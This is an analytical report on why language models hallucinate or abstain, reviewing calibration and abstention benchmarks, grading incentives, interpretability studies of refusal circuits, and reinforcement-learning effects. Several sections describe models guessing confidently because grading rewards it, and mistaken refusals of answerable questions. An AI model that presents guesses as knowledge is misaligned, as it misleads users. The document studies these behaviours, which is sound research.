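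The AUROC results from newer models are mixed. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared five models on three sets of questions. The models ranged from Ministral 3B, with about 3 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They tried nine ways of extracting a confidence score, most of which had the model judge its own answers. This table shows the best accuracy and the best AUROC that each of these two models reached on each test:

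| Test | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 / Ministral 3B | AUROC, GPT-4.1 / Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 74% / 40% | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 64% / 36% | 0.62 / 0.72 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 45% / 22% | 0.67 / 0.74 |

GPT-4.1 was about twice as accurate as the much smaller model on all three tests, but the smaller model had the higher AUROC on two of them. Across all five models, accuracy rose with size, but AUROC showed no consistent trend, and the most accurate model never had the best AUROC.

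The comparison depends on the choice of method, and picking the best of nine scores for each model favours lucky results. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's AUROC ran from 0.48 to 0.71 depending on the method. With only the simplest form of self-assessment, in which the model gives one answer and then judges it, GPT-4.1 is well ahead of Ministral on TruthfulQA (0.71 to 0.57), Ministral is ahead on MMLU (0.67 to 0.62), and they are nearly level on MedMCQA.

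A more important problem is that each model judged its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from small models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model did the classifying. A weak model's mistakes are often more obvious than a strong model's. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had a harder task than Ministral, so it could be the better judge even with an equal AUROC. A fairer comparison would have both models judge the same answers.

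But that would measure something different. Users who rely on a model's confidence need it to be lower on the mistakes that model actually makes. If a larger model is better at judging answers but also makes subtler mistakes, its refusals may be no better targeted than a smaller model's.

Other recent studies also find that the effect of size varies. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. As model size increased, the best AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.72 among Alibaba's Qwen models but fell slightly among Google's MedGemma models. For the imaginary model that answers its 50 most confident questions out of 100, the Qwen increase would raise the share of right answers from about 61% to 66%. That gain is small compared with the differences in accuracy between large and small models.

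ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence and scored them by the average squared gap between that confidence and the outcome, a measure called the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Some reasonably accurate models scored worse than the benchmark's random baseline. Similarly, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that the model with the lowest accuracy had the most informative confidence. It used signal detection theory, a framework from experimental psychology that separates an observer's ability to tell two things apart from the observer's threshold for responding.

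Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more factual mainly by learning more, and much less by getting better at recognising what they do not know. They conjecture that improving this recognition may be fundamentally difficult, because models have a limited ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The recent AUROC results fit this view, but they come from too few models and too many different methods to establish that such a limit exists.

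### Abstaining when no answer is available

Many studies count how often models decline questions they cannot answer, without measuring confidence. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) builds such a test from the update history of the video game Minecraft. Its 300 unanswerable questions concern features documented only after March 2025, and another 700 questions have answers in the older documentation. Each model received five passages from the older documentation with every question (retrieval-augmented generation).

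One unanswerable question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the supplied passages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B answered that the passages did not contain the answer, which counted as a correct abstention. Qwen3 32B answered that the item did not exist and so would provide zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no grounds for ruling the item out.

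Among 20 open-weight models, larger ones answered the answerable questions more accurately, with a rank correlation of +0.60 between accuracy and total parameters (p = 0.005). Model size had no statistically significant correlation with correct abstention. The correlation was −0.24 (p = 0.31) for total parameters and +0.21 (p = 0.37) when counting only the parameters a model uses for each word.

Twenty models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. In a sample this size, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.2 for total parameters, and from −0.3 to +0.6 for active ones. So having more active parameters might help noticeably, but having more total parameters seems unlikely to help as much as it does for accuracy. Several of the models also belong to the same family, so the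 sample is less informative than twenty unrelated models would be.

The supplied passages make the test quite different from closed-book question answering. With them, the average rate of correct abstention across all 40 model configurations rose from 17% to 56%. The correlations with model size come from tests with the passages, so they partly reflect how well a model can tell that a document lacks the answer. A model could do well by reading carefully, without knowing much about the limits of its own memory.

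Newer families such as Qwen3.5 often denied that an unfamiliar item existed. When Thakur and colleagues counted these denials as abstentions, their results for release date and for the effect of thinking changed. A grader on a closed-book test would probably mark "that item does not exist" as wrong if the item is real, so not counting denials as abstentions is closer to how this report counts errors.

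#### Questions about things that do not exist

Asking about invented subjects is another way to ensure that a model doesn't know the answer. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names to generate more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only names that never appeared in a corpus of over two trillion tokens. They asked models whether each subject existed, what it meant, when it originated and where it was found or took place, and counted any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination.

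The table gives hallucination rates for two families of models, averaged over the four kinds of question:

| Model | Invented terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 21% |

Qwen's hallucination rate fell steadily with size up to 14 billion parameters, then more than doubled in the largest model. Llama 3 70B hallucinated twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter version on terms and four times as often on the other names. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, hallucinated slightly less than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash on both sets.

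The wording of the question explains much of the difference between the two Llama models. When asked whether an invented term existed, the larger model hallucinated on 11% of prompts and the smaller one on 14%. When asked what the term meant, the larger model hallucinated on 51% and the smaller one on 26%. The larger model was therefore at least as good at recognising invented terms when prompted to check, but more likely to accept a question's assumption that the term was real. Its extra errors may come more from answering anyway than from failing to recognise an unfamiliar name.

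Hallucination rates also varied more between developers than they usually did between model sizes. On the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 7% of prompts and Gemma 3 12B on 73%, although the two are similar in size.

A test of invented names can't measure AUROC because it contains no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. A model that declined every question would score perfectly. To check for this, Jung and Gonen also asked about common real concepts. The models that declined most invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B, tended to decline more questions about real concepts too, so part of their success comes from a high threshold for answering.

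It is also unclear whether invented names are a good stand-in for rare facts, though Jung and Gonen argue that they are. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with rates on rare real concepts, compared with 0.322 for common ones. Models that are generally reluctant to answer will decline both invented and rare concepts more often, which raises the correlation, but the much weaker link with common concepts suggests that general reluctance doesn't fully explain it.

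Still, this shows only that models abstain at similar rates on the two kinds of question. Abstaining is always right for an invented concept, but for a rare real one it is right only if the model doesn't know the answer. A large model may know many rare facts that a small one doesn't, and questions about invented concepts don't test whether it can distinguish the rare facts it knows from those it doesn't.

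#### Other kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, using questions from 20 datasets. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on false assumptions, ask about matters of taste, or have no agreed answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on the average abstention rate of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

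This result is useful because the models come from one family and vary widely in size. But many of the questions test whether a model notices that information, such as a dog's weight, is missing from the prompt, which doesn't require it to know the limits of its memory. The automatic judge, a small Llama model, agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of replies, so grading errors could also hide modest differences between models.

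The part of the benchmark closest to closed-book testing uses questions whose answers changed after the models' training data ended. Models that answered more questions correctly were worse at abstaining on the outdated ones. A plausible reason is that a more knowledgeable model has memorised the old answer, which could make it more confident about a fact that is no longer true. On school maths problems with missing information, by contrast, more accurate models abstained more reliably.

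An earlier study, *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024), examined what models produce in place of a correct answer. It used the Pythia models, a family of eight sizes trained on the same data. Each model was prompted to complete a list of 25 items about a made-up subject, such as the manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, a nonexistent artist. Invented facts made up about 15% of the answers from models with under a billion parameters, which mostly repeated themselves, and over 30% of the answers from larger models.

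This doesn't show that the small models better recognised what they did not know, because none of the Pythia models ever abstained. The larger ones were better at producing plausible new items. The prompt also required 25 entries, which gave the models little opportunity to stop.

Ivgi and colleagues found a partial exception in the chat version of Llama 3 70B, which often ended its lists early or changed the subject. It gave fewer answers of every kind, but a similar share of them were false. We would expect this if extra training had made the model less willing to answer but no better at telling which of its answers were false.

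Prompts can have a similar effect, so it is risky to compare models of different sizes using a single instruction. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to abstain below a stated level of confidence, it hardly ever did so until the level reached 80%, although the same prompt worked for GPT-4o. Of 20 rewordings with the same meaning, 13 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the instruction demanded complete confidence. Researchers who used only the original wording might have concluded that Gemma couldn't recognise its own uncertainty.

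### When ignorance makes abstaining easier

OpenAI argues that a small model can sometimes recognise its limits more easily than a larger one. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", but a model that knows some Māori has to estimate how confident it is in its answer.

A model that understands nothing in a language can decline every question in it without losing any right answers. A model that partly understands the language has to judge each question separately, and any threshold it uses will probably let through some wrong answers and withhold some right ones. This fits the finding that small models' answers are easier to classify, and may help explain why Ministral 3B had the higher AUROC on medical questions, of which it answered only about a fifth correctly. It also fits the small commercial models that guess less than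 larger models in the same family.

But small models don't always decline when they lack the facts. Qwen 3 1.7B hallucinated about invented names more often than Qwen 3 4B, 8B or 14B, and the small Pythia models repeated earlier items when they ran out of facts. A model has to recognise that a question is beyond it and also learn that it may decline. OpenAI's example concerns a whole language, where a model could decline every question. Most closed-book tests mix facts the model knows with similar facts it doesn't, so a blanket rule would also discard right answers.

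OpenAI adds that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. In the strict sense of calibration, a small model that gets 20% of specialist questions right could be perfectly calibrated on average by attaching 20% confidence to every answer, without examining any question in detail. But with any confidence threshold above 20%, it would decline every question, including the fifth it would have got right. To answer those and decline only the rest, it would need a good AUROC, and the fact that calibration takes little computation is no reason to think a small model can easily achieve that.

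## Why do models with more knowledge still guess?

Language models guess largely because their training rewards right answers and rarely rewards declining to answer. Learning more facts doesn't change those rewards. It may even make guessing more common, because a model that has learned a little about a subject can treat a question as familiar without having learned the answer.

### Facts that appear only once

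In 2025 a team led by Adam Tauman Kalai at OpenAI proved that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, will produce some false statements if it is well calibrated, even if all the text it learns from is true.

The proof links writing to an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A well-calibrated model that does this task badly must also write some false statements, at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on an equal mix of true and false statements.

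Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, and a model that has never seen the date can't distinguish it from the 364 wrong ones. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai's team used a method from Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

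The full bound subtracts three corrections:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures the model's miscalibration. With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the floor is about 18%.

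Saying "I don't know" counts as a valid response here, so this is a lower bound on the overall error rate. In the team's simplified setting, writers either answer a question or say they don't know, with a fixed chance of each. A base model that imitates them will answer an unfamiliar question about as often as they answer questions, however many other facts it has learned. More knowledge would lower its overall error rate without changing its guessing rate on missed questions.

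Actual error rates can be well above the floor. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that academic papers usually appear in many places, including websites, CVs and other papers' references, so few should be one-off facts. Yet models often invent references. The paper suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

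The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered questions from a fixed table and declined all others would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than human writers do.

### The break-even rule

Further training could teach models to decline more often, but the usual way of grading them discourages it. Suppose a model has a probability *c* of answering a question correctly. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score for answering is:

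*c* − (1 − *c*)*L*

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If we call that break-even confidence *t* and solve for the penalty, we get *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, which is a mistake.)

Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so a guess is worth making at any level of confidence. OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. If it names a random date, it has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, but it gets none for admitting it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, seemed likely to score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

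They also tested whether this grading would put developers off a simple way to reduce errors. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether their two replies agreed. If the replies disagreed, the model abstained. The table shows each model's results before and after adding this check, calculated from rounded scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Overall error rate | Guessing rate on missed questions |
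|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 97% → 23% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 86% → 24% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 92% → 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 48% → 30% |

The check removed about 7 of GPT-5's right answers per hundred questions and about 30 of its wrong ones. For all four models, a developer would reject the check if they compared versions by accuracy alone, but adopt it if they used the net score.

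This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Anthropic competes on the same leaderboards as OpenAI and Google, yet its models have usually guessed less. Telling models about the penalty for wrong answers doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Kalai and colleagues stated a penalty of 3 or 9 in each question, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. They either overestimated their chances of being right or kept answering out of habit despite the instruction.

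A comparison of two small OpenAI models separates guessing from knowledge more clearly. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of SimpleQA questions right and the older o4-mini got 20.2%, so the two models know about the same amount. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Of the questions each model didn't get right, GPT-5-mini guessed on about 25% and o4-mini on about 97%, which probably explains o4-mini's higher accuracy.

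GPT-5-mini had also mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When it could abstain, 43% of its answers were right. The new instruction led it to attempt about 62 more questions per hundred, which added only about six right answers.

### Familiar names

Studies of what happens inside models suggest how learning about a subject could make a model guess more. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate patterns. Some patterns indicated whether the model recognised an athlete or a film as one it could recall facts about. The autoencoders were trained on a base model, but altering these patterns in the chat version changed how often it refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training made use of the base model's existing ability to recognise names.

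*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and found that it declines to answer by default. A question about something the model knows activates features that "inhibit this default circuit", so the model answers (quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*). The mechanism misfires if the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question, and the model guesses.

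IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test of this idea. Claude declined to answer when researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. When they injected a signal suggesting the name was familiar, Claude began to invent an answer.

A name can become familiar long before a model has learned everything that people might ask about it. Suppose a test asks one question about each of 100 people, and a model answers whenever it recognises the name. The table follows this imaginary model through three stages of training:

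| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names it recognises | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Answers it knows | 15 | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Guessing rate on missed questions | 6% | 60% | 100% |
| Error rate when answering | 25% | 38% | 10% |

If the model recognises a share *r* of the names and knows a share *k* of the answers, its guessing rate is (*r* − *k*)/(1 − *k*). The model gives more wrong answers after learning a little and fewer after learning a lot, but its guessing rate rises throughout. By the end it recognises every name, so it never declines to answer.

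The Batkin test shows that a signal of familiarity can cause a false answer. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers added the signal themselves and the example concerns one name in one small model. A real model may respond to how familiar both the name and the particular fact are. If so, the guessing rate would rise less steeply than in the table.

### The commit-abstain circuit

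A model may also answer when it has internal signs that it shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. In one set, the unanswerable questions had no definite answer. In the other two, they came with a text that lacked the information needed to answer them.

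Just before a model starts its reply, it has a score for every possible first word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score for a word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score for a word that would begin a refusal. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

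To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each MLP sublayer, the two main kinds of component in these models. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure, typically about 5% of the total. Components that push the model towards answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that push it towards declining. Even when a model eventually declined, its margin shifted further towards answering until about 80% of the way through the network.

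Strengthening either group up to threefold had opposite effects:

| Change to the model | Declines an answerable question | Answers an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Strengthen the components that favour answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Strengthen the components that favour declining | 41.5% | 19.7% |

The components that promote answering had a stronger effect than those that promote declining. Boosting the first group tenfold almost eliminated mistaken refusals, but the models still answered a substantial share of unanswerable questions even after a thousandfold boost to the second group.

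Removing components gave less consistent results. Without those that favour declining, models switched from declining to answering in 17.1% of cases and from answering to declining in 7.8%. Removing those that favour answering also made models answer more, when it should have produced more refusals. Models switched to answering in 31.7% of cases and to declining in 3.4%. The AUROC also fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when Nguyen and colleagues removed the same number of other components at random. So besides pushing the model to answer, these components help it distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

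Each change in the table reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, as moving the answering threshold would. Nguyen and colleagues did better with a small network that read each component's contribution separately. It chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the models' own margins, and reduced mistaken refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models evidently contain useful information about whether a question is answerable, but lose it when they combine the components' contributions into a single decision.

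On this account, unsupported answers come from poor control rather than missing knowledge, so there is no obvious reason for more knowledgeable models to guess more. Size may even help slightly, since the larger model's margin had a higher AUROC in all five model families, by 0.05 to 0.13. But two of the three question sets test reading, and the study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up almost all of closed-book tests.

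### Wrong answers about known facts

More knowledge can only fix errors caused by missing knowledge. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these errors from errors about facts the model already knows. They collected six answers to each question from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a fact as known if all six answers contained the right answer and as missing if none did, and set aside the rest.

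Changing the prompts then led the models to give wrong answers about the known facts. When the prompt told them to be entirely factual and precise and included one worked example, they got 4–12% of these questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but now named the Arctic fox. When the prompt opened with three questions that had been answered incorrectly, the error rate rose to 11–24%.

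Simhi and colleagues tried to correct both kinds of error with an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". It fixed 9–51% of the errors about known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but only 0.8–3.2% of those about missing facts, since a better prompt can only help a model recall what it has learned.

Some errors about known facts may still reflect weak knowledge. The six answers came from similar prompts, so a model could get all six right and know the fact only weakly.

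As models grow, a larger share of their errors seems to involve facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 models had failed to store 85% of the tested facts at 1 billion parameters, but only 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, the share of facts they had stored but couldn't recall rose to a peak of 33% with thinking and 40% without. For GPT-5.2, recall failures made up over 70% of errors.

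Reversed questions, such as which band first played at a club instead of where the band first played, give one sign that models have stored facts they fail to recall. Models did worse on reversed questions than on the originals when they had to produce the answer themselves, but just as well or better when they could choose from four options.

If a familiar name is enough to prompt an answer, a model should be especially likely to guess when it holds a fact but can't recall it. The recall tests can't confirm this because Calderon and colleagues asked for an answer every time, and over 95% of the replies were clearly right or wrong.

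Even without this effect, errors about known facts can make knowledgeable models look more inclined to guess, because tests count these slips as guesses.

### Training models to reason

Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know can teach it to guess. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train models to reason, can also do this through its rewards. The model attempts many problems, usually in maths or coding, and receives a reward when its final answer is right. If a wrong answer and a refusal both get no reward, guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

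*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Before and after training, it tested how often the models declined unanswerable questions from three sets, two of maths problems and one of factual questions. The models declined some of these questions before training. Afterwards, refusal rates had fallen by more than 80% in some cases, and eight of the twelve rates, one for each model on each set, were 1% or lower.

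Song and colleagues repeated the training, but made a tenth of the problems unanswerable and rewarded the models for declining those. The three larger models now declined 70–99% of the unanswerable test questions. Their accuracy on five maths tests usually fell by five points or less. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved on the maths questions.

This training teaches models to recognise unanswerable questions, which isn't the same as recognising their own ignorance. Under these rewards, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the question is to be unanswerable. If it knows that a question has an answer, it gets no reward for declining, even if it doesn't know the answer. The factual test set contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. None of the answerable tests asked for facts, so a model that declined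 every factual question would have seemed to improve.

Reasoning may add to the problem. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with identical data and rewards. One copy had to reason before acting and the other acted directly. Tool hallucination, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, rose moderately in the copy that acted directly and much more in the one that reasoned. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a review of this research, reports that training on school maths alone also raised tool hallucination, although the problems involved no tools. Inventing a tool is a different failure from inventing a fact, so the effect on closed-book questions could be smaller.

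Other experiments suggest the opposite, and most of them changed the reward. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" when none of their sampled attempts reached the right answer. This reduced a measure of hallucination by 58–72% on maths and common-sense questions, while the models still answered 86–91% of them. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a reward for efficient reasoning also makes models better at abstaining when a task lacks necessary details.

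*KARL* (2026) is closer to closed-book testing because it trained models on factual questions. A simple right-or-wrong reward removed abstention entirely. A reward that accounted for what the model knew reduced the hallucination rate on one set of factual questions by 38.6% for a Llama model and 20.3% for a Qwen model, compared with prompting alone, and accuracy rose slightly in both. Some other rewards for abstaining made models abstain too often, and with one training setting a model soon declined every question.

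*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) shows that the choice of training questions strongly affects guessing in models that search for information. A model trained with no unanswerable questions declined 0.5% of test questions and answered 47% correctly. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, it declined 52% and answered 31% correctly. Among the questions it did not answer correctly, the share it guessed on instead of declining fell from about 99% to 25%, but it also declined many questions it would have got right.

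Reasoning also helps a model recall more, a benefit that these comparisons can hide. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of facts they hadn't stored. But *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is less likely to be right. A reasoning model can therefore recall more facts on a test and still be as ready to guess about the rest.

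### Does knowledge make guessing more likely?

Most of these explanations predict no link between how much a model knows and how readily it guesses. Imitating human writers, right-or-wrong grading and poor internal control all encourage a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer, however much it knows overall. That fits the March 2026 results from AA-Omniscience, where accuracy was almost unrelated to the guessing rate. It also fits the large differences between developers, who choose their own rewards.

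The familiar-name mechanism predicts a positive link between knowledge and hallucination, because a model that learns more recognises more names. Errors about known facts would also produce a positive link. The results for the Qwen3.5 family and for the 30 most accurate configurations point weakly in this direction.

If familiar names strongly encouraged guessing and training couldn't offset this, the link between knowledge and guessing should be much clearer. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, knows a great deal and still declines most of the questions it can't answer. A more direct test would be to ask models for equally obscure facts about well-known and obscure people. If familiarity matters in practice, models should guess more often about the well-known people, and this extra guessing should extend to lesser-known names as models learn more.

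## Can a model be made to guess less without knowing more?

Developers can make a model guess less without teaching it more facts, and several have probably done so since 2025. The evidence comes from pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy but very different guessing rates. How much a model loses by becoming more cautious depends on how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

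### Pairs of models with similar accuracy

In February 2026 Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro, then the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 88% to 50%, while the new model's accuracy, 53%, was comparable to the old model's. The March table from Jackson and colleagues shows a similar change, with the guessing rate falling from 91% to 50% and accuracy from 55.9% to 55.3%.

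Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3 Pro, while its right answers fell by less than one per hundred. Both models have a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so they probably learned from text of the same period, though they may not know exactly the same facts. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Google did not disclose Gemini 3.1 Pro's training methods, so outsiders can't tell what changed.

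In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini similarly gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than o4-mini. The table adds AA-Omniscience results for the same two models, with GPT-5 mini at high effort, and three more pairs from the March results. GLM models come from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and MiMo models from Xiaomi.

| Earlier → later model | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Guessing rate on missed questions | Error rate when answering |
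|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 → 55 | 40 → 22 | 91% → 50% | 42% → 29% |
| o4-mini → GPT-5-thinking-mini (SimpleQA) | 24 → 22 | 75 → 26 | 99% → 33% | 76% → 54% |
| o4-mini → GPT-5 mini | 25 → 24 | 60 → 41 | 80% → 54% | 71% → 63% |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 41 → 38 | 49 → 32 | 82% → 51% | 55% → 46% |
| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | 29 → 27 | 64 → 25 | 90% → 34% | 69% → 48% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash → February 2026 update | 25 → 20 | 68 → 39 | 91% → 48% | 73% → 66% |

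Each of the six later models is slightly less accurate than the earlier model in its pair but gives far fewer wrong answers. I chose these pairs because their guessing rates differ so much, so they show that a large drop in guessing is possible, not that new models usually guess less. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro but guessed on 92% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

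GPT-5 mini and o4-mini differ less on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA. The AA-Omniscience prompt invites models to abstain, which may have led o4-mini to guess less, while GPT-5 mini guessed more than it did on SimpleQA.

### The cost of answering fewer questions

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test. We rank its answers by confidence and keep only the top 20, then the top 40, and so on, counting the rest as unanswered. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and plotting the error rate when answering against coverage gives a curve.

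The table gives five points on this curve for each of three imaginary models. Model A gets 19 of its 20 most confident answers right, then 15, 9, 5 and 2 in the next four groups of 20, for a total of 50. Model B also gets 50 right, but its right answers are spread more evenly across the groups, at 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6. Model C knows more and gets 20, 18, 14, 9 and 4 right, for a total of 65.

| Coverage | Model A (50 right, AUROC 0.85) | Model B (50 right, AUROC 0.66) | Model C (65 right, AUROC 0.86) |
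|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% wrong | 30% wrong | 0% wrong |
| 40% | 15% | 35% | 5% |
| 60% | 28% | 40% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% | 45% | 24% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 35% |

If a developer raises Model A's answering threshold until it answers only 60 questions, it gives 33 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones, some of which were lucky guesses. Its guessing rate on missed questions falls from 100% to 30%. When Model B also answers only 60 questions, it gives 26 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones.

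Changing the threshold changes how many questions a model answers, but not its error rate at a given coverage. To lower that error rate, the model has to know more, as C does, or get better at sorting its right answers from its wrong ones, as A does compared with B. If a user can accept an error rate of 15%, Model A can answer 40 questions and Model C a little over 60. Model B exceeds that rate even on its 20 most confident answers.

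We can apply the same reasoning to the real pairs. Suppose each later model would give the same answers as the earlier one but withholds those it is least sure of. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, we can calculate an AUROC from the numbers of right and wrong answers withheld. It is about 0.93 for the Gemini pair, 0.88 for GLM, 0.77 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and 0.69 for MiMo. MiMo's is the lowest even though the update gave up almost 5 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones. Since 73% of the earlier model's answers were wrong, even withholding answers at random would have removed mostly wrong ones.

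These estimates are probably too high if the later model also learned new facts, because its new right answers offset some of the right answers it withheld. Comparing OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA implies an AUROC of about 0.90, while two runs of GPT-5-mini by Kalai and colleagues, with and without the no-penalty instruction, imply only about 0.81. The second estimate is safer because both sets of answers come from the same model.

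A model gains very little from caution if its confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are right. When Kumaran and colleagues raised the internal confidence of Gemma 3 27B from its lowest setting to its highest, the model gave about 60 more answers per hundred questions, and half of those additional answers were right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered hardly changed because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62.

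### Changing the prompt

A user can often make a model abstain more by asking it to, though the effect varies widely between models. Kumaran and colleagues gave five models multiple-choice questions with the option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. Four models abstained on between 27% and 82% of the questions. The analysis excluded the fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4%.

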